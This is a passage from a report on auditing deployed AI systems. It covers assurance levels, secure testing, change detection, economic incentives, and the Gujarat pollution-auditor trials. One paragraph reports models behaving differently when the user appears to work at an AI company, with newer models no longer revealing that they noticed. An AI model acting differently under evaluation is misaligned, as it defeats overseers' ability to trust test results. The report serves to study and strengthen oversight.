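| 3. High | Several years; full access to every model; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips |
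| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams; unannounced inspections; tamper-evident records | The company is complying with agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the first level, the auditor trusts most of what the company says and draws a conclusion about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the minimum for developers of frontier AI, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the best. They count the evaluation group METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples.

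At the second level, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, and checks that the model it tested is the one people are using. The authors recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected it to be possible by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves.

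The first two levels can reveal mistakes and carelessness, but the upper two are meant to reveal deliberate deception as well. The fourth is modelled on arms control and could, for example, verify compliance with a safety agreement between the United States and China. Inspectors might take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

The upper two levels are not yet feasible, according to the paper. To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that the company has left nothing important out. The information needed to confirm this is often what the company most needs to keep secret, and the auditor has to keep checking it as the systems change. The paper estimates that, with heavy investment, the third level might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but it describes both dates as uncertain.

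Their cost estimates are also very rough. A first-level audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a second-level audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for the largest AI companies, but many businesses like the furniture shop could not afford them.

More access also helps only if the auditor understands what it reveals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that assurance schemes of this kind were made for engineered systems whose principles are well known, whereas advanced AI's behaviour is much less well understood. An auditor with access to all of a model's weights may still be unable to explain why the model approved a refund.

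### Tools for completeness and confidentiality

The simplest way to find out what a company has left out is to put auditors in its offices. US regulators already do this at large banks and nuclear power plants. Resident auditors, also called embedded evaluators, can follow up a puzzling document by asking the person who wrote it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends giving them employee-like access to internal systems, documents and staff. It also calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. This goes well beyond current expectations. *Comprehension Audits* describes a voluntary standard for evaluators that covers access to AI systems, data and documents but does not require access to the development process, the code or the people involved.

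Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors mainly need access to people. He said a million documents can be as useless as none. But he worries that auditors who have a desk in the office and go to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise the people they have befriended. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors might help, but it would remove people who have just learned how the company works.

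Auditors can also look for omissions by checking records of computing use. Training a large model takes many chips for a long time. An auditor who knows how many chips a company has, and can account for how it used them, can work out the maximum size of any model the company could be hiding. This accounting is technically difficult, and auditors at the lower levels would have to take the company's figures on trust. It also misses dangerous acts that use almost no computing power, such as an employee switching off a safety filter or carrying out a model's weights on a memory stick. For these cases, Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting and rewarding whistleblowers.

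Secure test environments let an auditor test a model without being able to copy it, and prevent the company from seeing the auditor's questions. One older method is the "clean room", which companies planning a merger often use to let only approved people study sensitive files. Newer systems run the test inside a protected area of a chip. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one with the software PySyft, but only on small models that were not in public use. The method would have to become much more efficient to handle the largest models.

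Cryptography might eventually let a company prove some things without showing an auditor the evidence. The company would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of tamper-evident fingerprint of its model. It could then use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the furniture shop's case, for example, the developer could prove that the model now answering customers was the one the auditor had examined, while keeping the weights secret. These proofs still need too much computing for practical use at scale. They also establish only properties specified in advance, so a proof that the model has not changed would not reveal a fault it had from the start.

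### Deciding which changes matter

If certificates lapse when a system changes materially, auditors need a definition of material change, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on one for AI. Financial auditors can ask whether an error is large in relation to a company's accounts. AI has no equivalent measure, and the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its effect. Adding one sentence to the furniture shop's instructions could double its refunds, while moving the system to different servers might make no difference.

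Automatic checks cannot distinguish a harmless update from a dangerous one, and the best of them react to almost any change. In laboratory tests, the one-letter check by Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of additional training. Their later method relies on near-ties, where a model is almost equally likely to choose either of two words. They showed mathematically that an exact tie becomes sensitive to arbitrarily small changes in the model as the randomness in its answers approaches zero.

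Alerts could be frequent. In the group's hourly monitoring, suspected changes ranged from 0.8 per endpoint per year at one host, Chutes, to 2.2 at another, Fireworks, though the second figure is based on only nine changes. If every change suspended a certificate for four weeks, an agent on a typical Fireworks endpoint would be without one for about nine weeks a year. Its owner might learn to ignore suspensions, or put off a useful security fix to avoid one.

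A sensible response to the alert is to run a quick test of behaviour, and to suspend the certificate only if the test finds a problem or the change breaks a stated condition. The test has to cover the behaviour being certified. Chauvin and colleagues compared their check with one that tracks a model's answers to 100 algebra questions, which would cost about $332 a year if run hourly at GPT-4.1's prices. That is affordable and would show whether the model had become worse at algebra, but it could miss a change in how cautiously the model handles refunds.

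The checks can also miss changes that matter. All the methods in the comparison had trouble detecting LoRA, a common and cheap form of additional training that adds a small set of new weights. The laboratory tests covered additional training, deleted weights and random noise, but not new instructions or filters. Brundage and colleagues say there has been little research on whether outsiders can reliably detect such changes. A check on the developer's model would not detect that the furniture shop had raised its own refund limit to $500. The auditor would need the shop's records or a test of the agent itself to find that out.

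### Tests that companies and models can learn

A company that knows the test can prepare for it. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this happens. If a rule sets a maximum score for risk or bias and lowering the score costs money, companies have a reason to stop just below the limit. Test questions can also leak into the data used to train later models. Because AI systems generalise, training on similar questions may be enough to improve the score without making the system safer.

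Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on auditors' questions without permission. They also suggest planting distinctive "canary" data in the tests to help show later whether a company trained a model on the tests. But unless the test runs in a secure environment, the questions pass through the company's servers, and the auditor has to trust the promise.

Auditors can write new questions each time, which would also make repeated audits closer to independent, as the delay formula assumes. But new questions make results harder to compare. If the furniture shop's agent pays out on more false claims in May than in January, the claims used in May might have been more convincing. An auditor can reduce this problem by keeping some questions secret for reuse and replacing the rest.

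The model may also behave differently for an auditor, even if nobody at the company intends it to. Krywko describes an experiment in which the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. When the user seemed to work at an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

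Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing random conversations does not help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both staged tests, which can explore dangers that no customer has met yet, and samples of ordinary traffic, which can show whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

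### Standards that age

Even an honest and thorough audit can use an outdated standard. Manheim and colleagues point out that in less than a year ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to interpret images and a connection to an image generator. A standard written for the original text-only product would have missed much of what the later one could do. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began linking several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Manheim and colleagues say that no internal audit had tested for this in advance, because it had seemed speculative.

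They call the creation of fixed audit standards harmful because the standards multiply, contradict one another and quickly go out of date. They propose a permanent audit standards board in which companies, auditors, regulators and the public would take part. It would set general principles, add minimum rules where necessary and issue guidance as new cases arose. US accounting has a similar body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which regularly advises on new questions. For AI, a principle might require a company to disclose how it tests for dangerous behaviour, without naming a method that could be obsolete by the next year.

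The confusion they describe is real. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* counted more than 28 approaches to auditing whole AI systems, aimed at 33 different qualities, and over half of the documents it reviewed did not specify the auditor's role. But a board may not move fast enough. Manheim and colleagues themselves note that the US standards agency NIST regularly updates its cryptography standards, yet these have not kept pace with the use of cryptography in digital securities.

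A board could also come under the control of the industry it serves. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) considers this worry justified for AI standards in general, and Manheim and colleagues accept that a board would not remove it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) therefore sees a place for informal audits by outsiders, who can examine a new product before any standard exists for it. Outsiders can react quickly, but their results are hard to compare and easier for a company to dismiss.

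A board would also have to settle disputes that better technology cannot, such as whether a company may repair a fault before the public hears about it. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and companies to cooperate, and would allow repairs before publication. Manheim and colleagues think auditors should report serious failures even after the company has fixed them, because a patch rarely removes the underlying weakness and other companies could learn from the failure. The furniture shop's customers might see only a valid new certificate under the first approach, while under the second they would also learn that the agent had been paying out on 4% of false claims.

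## Economic models: why companies avoid audits and paid auditors go easy

In the earlier example, the furniture shop ordered an audit and its auditor reported what it found, but economic theory gives reasons to doubt that either would happen. An audit can cost a company more than it gains, even when the public would gain a lot, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year can lose money by being frank. Economic models make these conditions precise, but they show only what follows from their assumptions, not how often it happens in practice. The dollar figures and scores in the worked examples are hypothetical.

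### When a company buys an audit

Let H be the harm that an audit would prevent and a the share of it that the company would otherwise bear, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. Let M be any extra sales or cheaper insurance the audit brings. On the other side are the fee F, the cost of delay D, and R, the expected cost of what the auditor may find. A company that cares only about profit buys the audit when

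aH + M > F + D + R

Suppose an audit of the chat assistant would prevent $50 million of harm, and the company would bear 10% of that harm. The fee and the delay cost $6 million, and M and R are zero. The company would spend $6 million to save $5 million, so it declines the audit, although society would gain $44 million.

The company's own decision is close. It would buy the audit if courts made it bear 13% of the harm, or if a certificate brought in $2 million of profit. But R can easily lead it to decide against the audit. R covers costs that arise because someone found the fault, such as a postponed launch or a report that a claimant's lawyer can demand to see. A company that already suspects a serious fault therefore has a strong reason to keep auditors out.

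If every material change requires a re-audit that costs $1 million in fees and delay, monthly changes cost the company $12 million a year. The benefits grow more slowly than the costs, because most re-audits of a decent product find little. The company can save money by updating less often or by arguing that fewer of its changes are material.

Each audit also tells a company more about its system's risks, and that knowledge can hurt the company. Free information normally can't hurt someone who decides alone, since they can ignore it, but other people may later learn that a company had an audit report. Depending on the law, a company that knew of a danger and did nothing may be worse off in court than one that never looked. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gave their expert opinion that without liability protection, companies and others may have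 strong reasons to suppress information about risks. Ignorance is an imperfect defence, however, since a court may ask what a careful company would have known.

### How rivals raise the price

Suppose the $6 million is a $2 million fee plus $4 million of profit that moves to a rival during the delay. If both companies buy audits, both are delayed and neither loses customers to the other. The table shows one company's gain in millions of dollars.

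| | Rival buys an audit | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company buys an audit | +3 | −1 |
| Company skips it | +4 | 0 |

The company makes $1 million more by skipping the audit, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip it and gain nothing, although each would gain $3 million if both bought audits. A rule that binds both companies would solve this problem, while a voluntary pledge would leave each with a reason to back out. In this version the $44 million also understates society's gain, because the $4 million only moves from one company to another.

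*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it as a warning. A warning helps defenders fix weak points, which lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. But dangerous capabilities appear more often in advanced projects, so a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they withhold evidence more often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

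Paying laboratories to publish can backfire in this model. With a larger reward, the shares rise to 33% and 50%, but the rival speeds up every time and accident risk ends up higher than with no warnings. A confidential channel to defenders works better. When Ding adds one to the first example, the rival speeds up after only about 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold.

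These numbers come from parameters Ding chose. The paper opens with Anthropic's public warning in April 2026 about its model Claude Mythos Preview, but Ding notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

### Why good companies might volunteer, and why they might not

So far, refusing an audit has not hurt the company's reputation with customers. A classic argument holds that refusing should hurt it badly. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) independently showed that buyers' suspicion can force companies to reveal what they know.

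Suppose companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each knows its own score and can prove it for free, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If every company stays silent, buyers expect 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then know that a silent company scores below 50 and expect 25, so companies between 25 and 50 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until all but the very worst companies have published, without any law requiring it.

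Fewer companies publish their audit scores when publishing is costly. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing costs a company the equivalent of 10 points. If every company below 20 stays silent, buyers expect a silent company to score 10 on average. A company scoring 20 also nets 10 by publishing, so companies below 20 do better by staying silent. At a cost of 30 points, every company below 60 stays silent, and at 50 points or more even a company with a perfect score gains nothing by publishing. The cost of an AI audit includes delay and legal exposure as well as the fee, so silence may be common among fairly good companies.

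*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) shows that unravelling also stops early if buyers cannot tell whether a company has anything to reveal. Suppose publishing is free again, but only half the companies have had a test and buyers do not know which. The untested companies would score 50 on average, and companies with bad results can hide among them. Only companies scoring above about 41 now publish. A company with a result of 30 keeps it secret, and buyers treat it as a 41. If 90% of companies have had the test, the cutoff falls to about 24. Bad results become harder to hide as testing becomes routine, or if the public can see who has had an audit. But a company can also avoid having a bad result to hide by not commissioning an audit.

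The argument also holds only if buyers can judge an audit's quality. Suppose half of all products are safe, strict auditors pass only those, and lenient auditors pass everything. If half of the unsafe products get a lenient pass, and buyers cannot tell the auditors apart, one in three passing products is unsafe. If all the unsafe products get a lenient pass, buyers learn nothing from a pass, and a safe company has no reason to pay extra for a strict auditor.

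Buyers of AI have this difficulty. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies often gave too little detail about their methods and did not define terms such as "without guardrails", which made models hard to compare.

A company may even stay silent because it is confident. *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites a study in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling schools the most likely. Another study found that the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not disclose them. A famous AI company may similarly feel it has little to prove. Unravelling works best when a test is cheap and familiar and buyers know that every company has taken it. Audits of deployed AI systems are still far from meeting those conditions.

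### When honesty pays the auditor

An auditor who has found a serious fault must decide whether to report it plainly. Let f be the yearly fee and s the chance that a bad report costs the auditor the client. The discount factor d is the value today of a dollar received in a year, so 0.9 means 90 cents. If the client stays for good, the future fees are worth

df + d²f + d³f + … = df/(1 − d)

and honesty costs the auditor s times this amount on average. If the auditor is lenient instead, there is a chance q that someone exposes it, and it then pays a penalty P, which includes fines, damages and business lost elsewhere. Honesty pays when

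qP ≥ s·d·f/(1 − d)

For example, with an annual fee of $2 million and a discount factor of 0.9, the future fees are worth $18 million. If a bad report has a 50% chance of losing the client, honesty costs the auditor $9 million on average. To offset that loss, the penalty must reach $90 million, or 45 years of fees, if the chance of exposure is 10%, but only $18 million if it is 50%. If the client cannot dismiss the auditor, s is zero, honesty costs nothing, and even a small penalty makes it the better choice.

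Large penalties have a limit, because an audit firm with $10 million in assets cannot pay $90 million. Making exposure more likely or dismissal harder avoids this limit. The formula also leaves out professional pride and the personal shame of being caught, which encourage honesty, and consulting work for the same client, which discourages it. The formula still applies to evaluators who charge no fee if f stands for the value they place on access to the company's next model.

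Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate. They found little evidence on how well other payment arrangements work and did not recommend any.

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes requiring a deposit from auditors of "skills", which are add-on packages for language models. Auditors vote on whether a skill is safe and forfeit part of their deposit if they vote wrongly. In the paper's model, honesty is the only stable strategy as long as the forfeit is larger than any bribe, and the paper assumes that no rational briber would offer more. That assumption may be reasonable for a small add-on, but a company with a billion-dollar launch at stake could afford a bribe larger than almost any deposit.

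### Shopping for a good result

A company can get a flattering result even if every auditor is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp showed this in 2009 for credit ratings, which grade the risk that a borrower will not repay a bond or other debt. The seller of the debt usually pays for the rating. In their model, each rating agency gives an unbiased forecast, but the seller can collect several and publish the one it likes best.

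Suppose a product deserves a score of 70. If it is simple, every auditor gives it 70 and the company gains nothing by shopping around. If it is complex, each auditor is equally likely to say 60 or 80. A company that asks two auditors and publishes the better result will publish an 80 three times in four, for an average of 75. With three auditors, the average is 77.5. Skreta and Veldkamp used this reasoning to argue that credit ratings became inflated shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, although sellers had been paying for them since the 1970s, because the assets had become more complex. Deployed AI systems are complex too, and honest auditors may well disagree about them.

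Companies can also shop for a better score from a single tester by submitting many versions of a product. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before releasing Llama 4. Simulations in that research suggest that trying 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points.

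*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the Journal of Finance in 2012) drops the assumption that credit rating agencies are honest. An agency posts its fee, examines the investment and proposes a rating, and the seller pays only if it chooses to publish the rating. No seller buys a bad rating, so the agency earns nothing by honestly proposing one. If the agency inflates the rating and the investment later defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore inflates the rating whenever its fee exceeds the value of the reputation it expects to lose.

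Some investors in the model recognize that ratings are inflated, while others take them at face value. Inflation is worse when more investors are trusting and when defaults are rare, as in a boom. It is also worse for large or repeat clients, which is relevant to AI because an auditor of the most capable systems has only a handful of possible clients.

Competition between rating agencies can make matters worse. A second agency adds information but also gives the seller another chance at a good rating. Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies serve the market less well than one when enough investors are trusting. But two honest agencies do better than one that inflates its ratings, so the model does not support monopoly in general.

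In this model, a rating agency has no reason to inflate its ratings if it is paid in advance, whatever rating it gives. The seller can still hide a bad rating, so the rules must also require publication of every rating. An agency that has already been paid may also skimp on the work, so someone has to supervise its methods. An AI company that pays its auditor in advance but can withhold the report has dealt with only the first problem, inflated ratings.

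The comparison with credit ratings is imperfect because a default is public, and the model assumes that investors can then tell whether the agency lied, whereas a fault in an AI system may never come to light. However, an AI company would struggle to bring in three auditors for months of deep inspection and keep two of the audits secret. It is more likely to shop beforehand, by choosing an auditor known to be lenient.

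Dave and colleagues simulated an AI evaluator funded partly by fees from the companies it scores. Companies could pay for early access to new tests and for repeated attempts, with only the best score counting. Language models played the companies, funders and regulator. In both runs, the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction widened by about 0.01, on scores typically around 0.7. Two runs can only suggest a direction, and the set-up made a widening gap more likely, because taking the best of several noisy scores raises the score without improving the product. The two runs also gave different results from 30 simpler, rule-based runs on whether the market would become more concentrated.

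### Paying auditors to stay alert

Tougher penalties for companies may achieve less than expected. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models one AI system checking another's work and finds a version of the "paradox of penalties", an older result about inspections.

Suppose a company gains $10 million from an unsafe shortcut but pays a $50 million fine if an auditor inspects. Shortcuts are profitable if the chance of inspection is below 20%. An inspection costs the auditor $1 million, and catching a shortcut earns it $5 million, so inspecting is worthwhile only if the company takes shortcuts more than 20% of the time. The two settle where neither gains by changing, with inspections and shortcuts each happening 20% of the time. If the fine doubles, the auditor inspects half as often, because that is now enough to deter the company. The company takes shortcuts as often as before,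 because that rate depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards. A fixed inspection schedule would stop the auditor from offsetting the larger fine with fewer inspections.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) compares two ways for a government to pay AI auditors when it cannot tell good ones from bad ones. In the model, audits are compulsory, and each auditor either invests in good methods, which detect unsafe development 60% of the time in the main example, or saves the money and detects nothing. Companies know which kind of auditor they have, and can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a good auditor. Unsafe companies develop faster but risk a disaster, and they have to slow down if an auditor catches them.

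Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch undermines good auditing. Companies behave safely when they see a good auditor, so that auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. The auditor then stops investing in its audits, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues call this an "adversarial incentive".

Their alternative is a "vigilant incentive", under which the government pays every auditor and takes the money back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. Let good methods cost the auditor 1 unit of profit and the payment be 1.2. A good auditor whose clients behave safely keeps the payment and ends up 0.2 ahead. A bad auditor whose clients exploit it loses the payment and ends up with nothing. In general, if r_l and r_h are the profits of bad and good auditors before the payment and p_l is the bad auditor's detection rate, the payment g must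 satisfy

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²)

Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. Bounties change almost nothing. Vigilant payments make good auditing common where companies would otherwise race ahead against society's interest. Some auditors still grow complacent, though, and some companies then become unsafe again.

The result is sensitive to several assumptions:

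- With 10 AI companies in place of 50, the payments work less well. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 makes no difference. This is a serious limitation for frontier AI, since the White House accord has only six signatories.
- If good methods cost more than the payment, auditors will not adopt them.
- The payments also do less if bad auditors catch some unsafe behaviour, because the two kinds of auditor then differ less.
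- If bounties make up 20% of the rewards, the scheme collapses. At 10% it can still work. A reputation system that favours auditors who make dramatic discoveries could act as a hidden bounty.
- A large enough fine for negligent auditors can drive out bad auditing, but if good auditors also risk the fine, nobody may want the job.

The government must also have enough expertise of its own to discover what the auditors missed. The model leaves out collusion, and the authors accept that a company could outbid the government with rewards for a favourable audit.

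Bova and colleagues find that audits do not always help. When the danger is low and speed is valuable, good auditors slow down useful work. In an example based on rough guesses about language models, audits mostly had this effect. The case for audits is stronger when the model includes harm to people outside the company.

### Which assumptions data can check

Researchers could measure some of these quantities if they had access to the records. Others depend on events that nobody sees.

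| Assumption | What could check it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The audit's fee and delay outweigh the company's gain | Contracts, launch schedules, sales records | Companies keep them private |
| Clients drop auditors after bad reports (s) | Records of which companies changed auditor, and when | AI has had few audits so far |
| Lenient auditors rarely get caught (q) | Second audits of a random sample | The second auditor needs the same access |
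| Buyers take audit results at face value | Experiments that show buyers different reports | Buyers seldom see full AI audit reports |
| The company bears only part of the harm (a) | Court awards and insurance claims | Few cases, many of them settled in private |
| The audit prevents a given amount of harm (H) | Comparison of similar systems with and without audits | Rare disasters leave too little to compare |

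Bolton and colleagues cite studies which found that corporate bond ratings got worse as Fitch, a third agency, became a stronger competitor, and that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. Another study found that agencies rated large issuers' products more favourably. These findings fit the model's predictions, but other changes in the same years could have contributed.

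The obstacles are greater in AI. Dave and colleagues point out that a model's true capabilities, its users' true satisfaction and a company's real reasons for its strategy are unobservable. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether companies delete personal data from their AI models. It assumes that the auditor already knows the relevant features of the AI model and how much data the company has to delete. It suggests that official registries and investigative powers could supply this information, but voluntary auditors don't have those powers.

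Effective auditing can be hard to evaluate. Bova and colleagues note that if it deters unsafe behaviour, there are few incidents from which to estimate how much an auditor would catch. To detect withheld findings, Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential evaluation records that companies would have to file with an oversight body or outside evaluator. Researchers can test the effect of payment directly by changing who chooses and pays the auditor and then checking the reports, as a team did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

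## Controlled experiments on how auditors are chosen and paid

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, introduced yearly outside audits for industrial plants likely to cause heavy pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

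The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, low prices suggested that auditors often skipped the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

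Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By random draw, 233 plants came under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones as a control group. The new rules made four changes:

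- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit. The paper calls these repeat measurements backchecks.
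- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

### What the auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors, so that they could compare audit reports with independent measurements under both systems. In the table, the first three rows combine eight air and water pollutants and are calculated from the paper's regression estimates. The last two cover airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

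| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| False "compliant" reports (the difference) | 29% | 5% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports by about four-fifths but did not eliminate them. Auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the backchecks found.

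The clustering of auditors' readings just below the limit is hard to explain without false reporting. If plants had aimed just below the limit to save money on filters, or the government had set it where most plants already were, the backchecks would have clustered there too. But at control plants, 59% of backchecks were over the limit for particles, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. Plants also knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their filters harder that day. That might explain some low readings, but it would not easily put nearly three-quarters of the readings in the same narrow band.

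Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time (9 in the first year and 15 in the second). Within the same firm, readings were still 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules, so the difference was not simply due to better auditors joining the new system.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, almost entirely because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of this gap. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the gap to 0.11, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

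The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because an accurate report put them at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

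Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though their costs leave out part of what plants spent on reducing pollution. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the regulator approved random allocation, fixed fees and backchecks in 2012 and implemented them in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, also credits the trial with the reform. In a permanent scheme, the people doing the backchecks could start colluding with the auditors, a risk that a two-year trial may not reveal.

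### Four changes at once

The trial tested the changes together, so it cannot show which one produced the results. The sample was too small to test each separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. Without backchecks, auditors could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant, and a reputation for leniency would still win business if auditors were not randomly assigned. In terms of the auditor's decision condition, random assignment removed the risk of losing the client and backchecks raised the chance of exposure.

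The trial gives limited evidence about the separate effects of these changes. When accuracy pay began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. Auditors also reported more accurately at control plants if they had recently had a backcheck. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that checking auditors' work and paying them for accuracy each have an effect. The trial gives no similar evidence about random assignment or the central pool, the two changes that took the choice and payment of the auditor away from the plant.

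### More visits, little change

In a second trial, run alongside the first, the same team tested the effect of more frequent inspections by the regulator itself. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate at some plants, with the targets of the extra visits chosen at random, raised compliance only slightly.

The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When left to its own judgement, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The team used the trial to model these choices. In simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

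A lottery may therefore work well for choosing auditors but poorly for deciding what to audit. If the same holds for AI, complaints and incidents should determine where most of the extra audits go.

### Leaning towards the client without meaning to

The worst Gujarat reports look like deliberate invention, because they include readings that nobody took. Auditors may also favour a client while believing they are impartial. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company they were examining had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had.

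Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. On average, they approved about 0.4 more of the five cases, a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. The effect is modest, but no money changed hands and the client was fictional. The auditors may also have been unusually careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after its collapse. However, the cases were harder than most accounting decisions, which left more room for bias.

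Two further experiments each used 112 volunteers who were not professional auditors. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They had a reason to be impartial, because they earned a $3 bonus if their estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

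In the first of these experiments, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but the estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Some advisers received a fixed fee, some received a share of the client's gains, and some depended on the client for future business. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private estimates, but each had only about nine advisers on each side, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the other experiment, every adviser received a fixed fee, and the gap was still $5.2 million.

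The auditor's decision condition assumes that auditors know the truth and decide whether to tell it. If they sincerely misjudge the evidence, heavier penalties for lying may have little effect, and a fixed fee may not be enough either. A second opinion from someone who has never worked for the company would help more. However, the volunteers had argued for one side before they tried to be neutral, which auditors are not supposed to do. They were more like an AI evaluator who advises a company on its safeguards and later audits them.

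### Inspecting the auditors

Financial auditing offers evidence on what happens when auditors' work is rechecked but clients still choose and pay them. In 2005 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that supervises auditors of listed companies, began inspecting foreign audit firms that had clients registered with the US securities regulator. The inspections created a natural experiment, in which an outside event roughly stands in for random assignment. Shroff found that financial reporting improved among all the clients of the inspected firms, even those not registered in the United States. US rules did not bind those companies, so a change in the rules cannot easily explain their improvement.

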